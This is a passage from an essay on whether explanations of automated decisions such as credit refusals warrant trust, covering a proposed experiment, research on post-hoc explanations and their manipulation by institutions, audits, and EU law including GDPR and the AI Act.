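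The experiment should pay people when the final answer is right, not when it is favourable. A loan application won't work because someone who could overrule her own refusal would do so whether or not it was a mistake. The experiment could instead use mazes, where the system picks an exit and the participant earns 50 cents if that exit is correct. Each person sees 40 mazes, and the system is wrong in ten of them.

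People with the right to overrule the system can replace its choice of exit with their own. Everyone else can only ask for a different exit, and the system's choice stands unless a reviewer agrees with them, so the system has power over this second group. Both groups should press the same button and name the same alternative, so that objecting takes equal effort.

The main measure for both positions would be how much more often people object to wrong exits than to right ones. If explanations raised this gap from 20 to 40 points among people who can overrule the system, but only from 20 to 25 among people who can't, the system's power would change the effect of explanations by (25 − 20) − (40 − 20), or −15 points. Participants should also rate the system's trustworthiness, to show whether their opinion of it changes along with their behaviour.

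People without the right to overrule the system might object less because their objections are less likely to succeed. A fifth and sixth group, with and without an explanation, could help separate this effect from deference. An announced lottery, not a person, would decide their objections, which would succeed at exactly the same rate as those sent to the reviewer. If these people objected as rarely as those who faced the reviewer, the low chance of success would be the likely cause.

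Further versions could replace the real explanation with an empty one, or use reasons that nobody can check. Some participants should choose an exit before they see the system's choice, which would show how much a prior opinion matters. Repeating the experiment with professionals would test the effect of expertise separately from that of power.

A study would need about 1,100 people across its four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the effect of explanation on people who apply a system and its effect on people subject to it. This assumes that people's sensitivity varies with a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 4,500 people.

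## Whether trust gained through explanation is deserved

An experiment that varied both power and explanation could show whether people trust a powerful system more when it explains itself, but not whether they should. Trust is deserved, or warranted, when someone has good grounds for it. An applicant refused by a fair bank might trust it only because its letter was polite, in which case her trust would be accurate only by luck.

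### From understanding to trust

The usual case for explanation has three steps:

1. An explanation helps a person understand how a system reached its decision.
2. Someone who understands the decision can judge the system.
3. Trust that rests on such a judgement is warranted.

The evidence that explanations help people understand a system is stronger than the evidence that they help people judge it. In the FCA's credit card experiment, people who learned how the algorithm weighed the data understood it better but judged its decisions less accurately. To judge a system, a person also needs some idea of what a good decision looks like and some way to test the explanation against that idea.

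*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes how human experts earn trust by explaining themselves. We ask an expert for reasons, compare them with our own expectations, and come to trust experts who are repeatedly right. The expert expects to deal with us again, and so has a reason not to give a false explanation. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and has little chance to test the explanation in it. The explanation must also be true, since even careful reasoning about a false account of the decision gives nobody grounds for trust.

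### A promise to explain

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, offer a better argument, which depends less on how well people can judge a model. They start from informed consent. A company that uses machine learning can't say in advance exactly what it will infer from people's data, so anyone who accepts its terms agrees to something partly unknown. From this they argue:

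1. Consent to unpredictable uses of data is incomplete unless the company assures people that they can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps to provide that assurance in a way nothing else does.
3. People therefore have a moral right to an explanation after the fact.

On Kim and Routledge's account, a company would owe a "remedial" explanation to people it had harmed or wronged and, on request, an "updating" explanation to anyone whose data it used. They argue for updating explanations because trust should change with the evidence, and people need evidence to decide whether to keep letting the company use their data.

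One of their examples is the Apple Card. When Jamie and David Heinemeier Hansson applied in 2019, David received a credit limit 20 times Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. This statement described the system in general and did not explain Jamie's limit.

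Kim and Routledge use a simple model to show what a specific explanation would add. The model multiplies each of the applicant's characteristics by a weight and adds up the results. The largest weights show what matters in general, but she needs to see the largest products to know what mattered in her case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that income has a weight of 0.9 and length of credit history 0.4. She is 0.2 units below average on income and 2.5 below on credit history. Income then lowers her score by 0.18 and credit history lowers it by 1.0, so a general list with income at the top would mislead her. A complex model's score can't be split this neatly among characteristics, and Kim and Routledge admit that researchers don't yet agree on what a good explanation of such a model would be.

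On their account, trusting a company is like accepting a promise. The applicant doesn't need to understand everything about the model, because the company has committed to answer for what it does. This is a claim about what makes trust reasonable, not a prediction that explanations will raise trust ratings.

The argument is weakest where systems have the most power. People consent, at least formally, when they apply for a credit card, but a government doesn't usually ask welfare claimants for consent before checking them for fraud. Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. Claimants may still have that right, but it would need another basis, such as equal treatment.

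It is also doubtful that explanation provides unique assurance. Kim and Routledge point out that compensation alone isn't enough, because people need to know what went wrong and who must correct it, and a real apology includes an explanation. Redress therefore needs explanation, but this doesn't show that a promise to explain is good evidence of trustworthiness, since a dishonest company can make the same promise. Kim and Routledge concede that a right to explanation can't fundamentally solve the problem of companies whose business depends on manipulating people, but they think it is a useful start because people who learn of a breach can lower their trust.

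### When the bank chooses the reason

Bordt and colleagues are more pessimistic about post-hoc explanations, at least where the two sides' interests conflict. They contrast cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, with adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may claim discrimination. Their argument for adversarial settings runs roughly as follows:

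1. The institution that made the decision chooses the explanation.
2. Several explanations fit the same decision.
3. The person affected can't check which of them is faithful.
4. The institution and the person have different interests.
5. The explanation therefore can't warrant trust.

Strong evidence shows that several explanations can fit one decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. In interviews for the study, 84% of practitioners said they met such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to settle them. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset with only 20 features.

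Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, used ten methods to look for changes that would have reversed a single credit refusal. One method found none, and the others gave widely different answers. One changed only the applicant's bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex.

Several counterfactual explanations can be true of the same model, so the institution can choose which one to give. As Goethals and colleagues point out, an explanation can be technically correct and still serve the provider's interests at the recipient's expense. For example, a provider can select explanations that conceal unfairness.

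Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision. In one test, two kinds of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even in those cases. In another, they trained a model on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same kind of model on random labels. The feature lists in the two models' explanations were hard to tell apart, so a reader could not have used them to judge whether the model had learned anything.

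These results concern complex models. A model made of a few rules leaves much less room to choose among explanations. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to such models, but they know of no research that tests this in an adversarial setting. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. That might leave less room to choose, but two methods can agree while both misrepresent how the model works.

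It's mostly true that applicants can't check an explanation. An applicant could test a counterfactual explanation by making the suggested change and reapplying, but this might take months and would show only whether the advice worked. Applicants could learn more by pooling their decisions and explanations. But *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) points out that even a good explanation of an algorithm doesn't prove that the institution uses it.

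A bank's interests conflict only partly with those of its loan applicants. The bank loses business when it refuses people who would have repaid, so it shares their interest in correcting such mistakes. Their interests diverge most when an honest explanation would reveal a trade secret or discrimination, and applicants most need the truth when the bank has discriminated against them.

### How much a reassuring letter proves

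Whether the explanation can warrant trust depends on how easily an unfair institution could produce the same one. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 70% chance that her bank's system is fair, and then receives a reasonable-sounding explanation. If fair banks always send such explanations and unfair banks send them with probability u, the chance that the system is fair becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3u).

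If unfair banks can always find a reasonable-sounding explanation, u is 1 and the chance that the bank is fair stays at 70%. She learns nothing about fairness from the letter, however clear it is. If the threat of inspection means that unfair banks can find such an explanation only 30% of the time, the chance rises to 89%.

Bordt and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for unchecked explanations, but an explanation can support some trust if unfair institutions would struggle to give it. Similarly, the promise to explain in Kim and Routledge's argument is evidence of trustworthiness only if untrustworthy companies are less willing to make it or less able to keep it. Explanations that count against the bank are often better evidence. If the letter lists a debt the applicant never had, she has good reason to distrust the decision, because the bank had no motive to invent the error.

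### Audits, formats, data and appeals

Independent audits probably do the most to stop an unfair institution from looking fair. An auditor who can submit test applications can check whether the explanations match the decisions, or whether the system treats men and women differently. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with this access should ignore the institution's explanations and test the decisions directly. The audit would then justify people's trust, and the explanation would add little. Bordt and colleagues are less sure how much auditors could establish in practice, and call for more research.

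Audits can also reveal patterns that no individual explanation would. De Bruijn and colleagues describe how the UK used AI to decide which visa applications needed more scrutiny. Critics feared this created a fast lane for white applicants. An official could explain each decision acceptably even if the overall pattern were unfair. De Bruijn and colleagues want regulators and review committees to have enough authority to counterbalance the people who build and use such systems.

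A prescribed format makes institutions easier to compare and limits their choice of explanation, but they keep some choice because explanations also depend on the model. In Bordt and colleagues' test on the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another that had made the same decision. A regulator could also prescribe a bad format, such as the letter stating the exact rule, which did worst in the FCA's experiment.

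People who can see their own data can check the facts they know best, though they can't discover a bad rule this way. An appeal helps if the reviewer can see the evidence, reconsider the case from scratch and reverse the decision. An appeal to an employee who sees only the original letter would add almost nothing. The possibility of an appeal also gives the bank a reason to explain its decision accurately, because somebody may check what it wrote.

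### What EU law grants

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some of these protections. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also obtain their data and "meaningful information about the logic involved".

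Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies, but these rules can still apply to the scoring. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that producing a score counts as an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in its preamble, which is not binding. The EU's top court clarified this in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that produced the assessment told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

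According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

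The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, but the applicant may still be unable to verify one. This worried the Vienna court that had referred the case. The court's expert recommended giving her the formula and the value the company had assigned her on each factor. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

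Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader in one respect because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

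Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed many of the Act's obligations for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The amended timetable, in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, does not postpone Article 86, but it does postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A lender might therefore argue that Article 86 covers nothing until December 2027, although the article refers directly to the list in Annex III.

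### Why the rule is acceptable

These rights mainly entitle people to a description of how an institution reached its decision. An applicant may receive an accurate description and still think the rule behind the decision is wrong.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people in her position also need a justification, which sets out the norms and values behind the system. "We refused you because of one debt collection account" is a description. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to explain why it treats one such account as decisive and why it considers this fair. They distinguish this from text that merely rationalises a single output.

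Their example is a system for rating jobseekers' employability, which Austria's employment agency planned to use until the country halted it in 2020. They drafted two information sheets for jobseekers. One presents arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm someone, and the other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system. They suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency followed those principles in practice.

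Outsiders can debate a justification without access to the model. They don't need the bank's code, for example, to discuss whether one debt should outweigh a high income. Justifications also direct attention to the rule itself.

But the institution chooses its justification too, so the problem of conflicting interests returns. A company can describe admirable aims and still run a bad system. In the e-commerce study, one sentence about customers' financial well-being was enough to reduce contacts with customer support. Kolářová and Schmude expect justifications to help people accept unfavourable decisions, which is desirable only if the decisions are sound. They recognise part of this problem and say that governing institutions, not the people affected, should be responsible for judging whether automated decisions are legitimate. They compare leaving that judgement to the people affected with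 cookie notices, which ask people to protect their own rights and lead many to give up.

Affected people can also help choose the rule. Kolářová and Schmude cite a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues in which community members helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. They chose how much weight to give factors such as income and travel time. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. They had better grounds for accepting them than someone who only reads a justification, because they had influenced the values the algorithm followed.

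### When honest explanations fail

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that an explanation can fail even when both sides are honest and want it to succeed. People may then have to trust a system that nobody can explain to them.

One mathematical model treats explaining something as connecting it to an idea the listener already has. The explainer has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, but neither knows which. The explainer tries one concept at a time until reaching a shared one. If every concept connects to every other, this takes N/(K + 1) attempts on average. With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 attempts if the two share nine and 10 if they share 99.

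Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two sides share fewer concepts than they hoped. Suppose they think it equally likely that they share 99 concepts or none, and that each attempt takes time worth 2% of the value of a successful explanation (these figures are invented). The first attempt has about a 5% chance of success, so it is worth making. After 14 failures, the chance has fallen below 2% and they should stop. If they do share 99 concepts, there is still about a 23% chance that they will give up before an explanation succeeds.

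The model shows why people may rely on a system they don't understand, but it doesn't show that their trust is warranted. Truong and colleagues themselves warn that trust is an inferior substitute for explanation. They worry that people will trust language models because of convincing but spurious explanations, and will then ask for fewer real ones.

A refused applicant also has less reason to trust than the listener in the model, who shares the explainer's goals. If the bank's explanation doesn't justify trusting the system, she might look for an independent audit or a published record of the system's mistakes. If neither exists, she has no good reason to trust the system, even if she can't afford to contest its decision.
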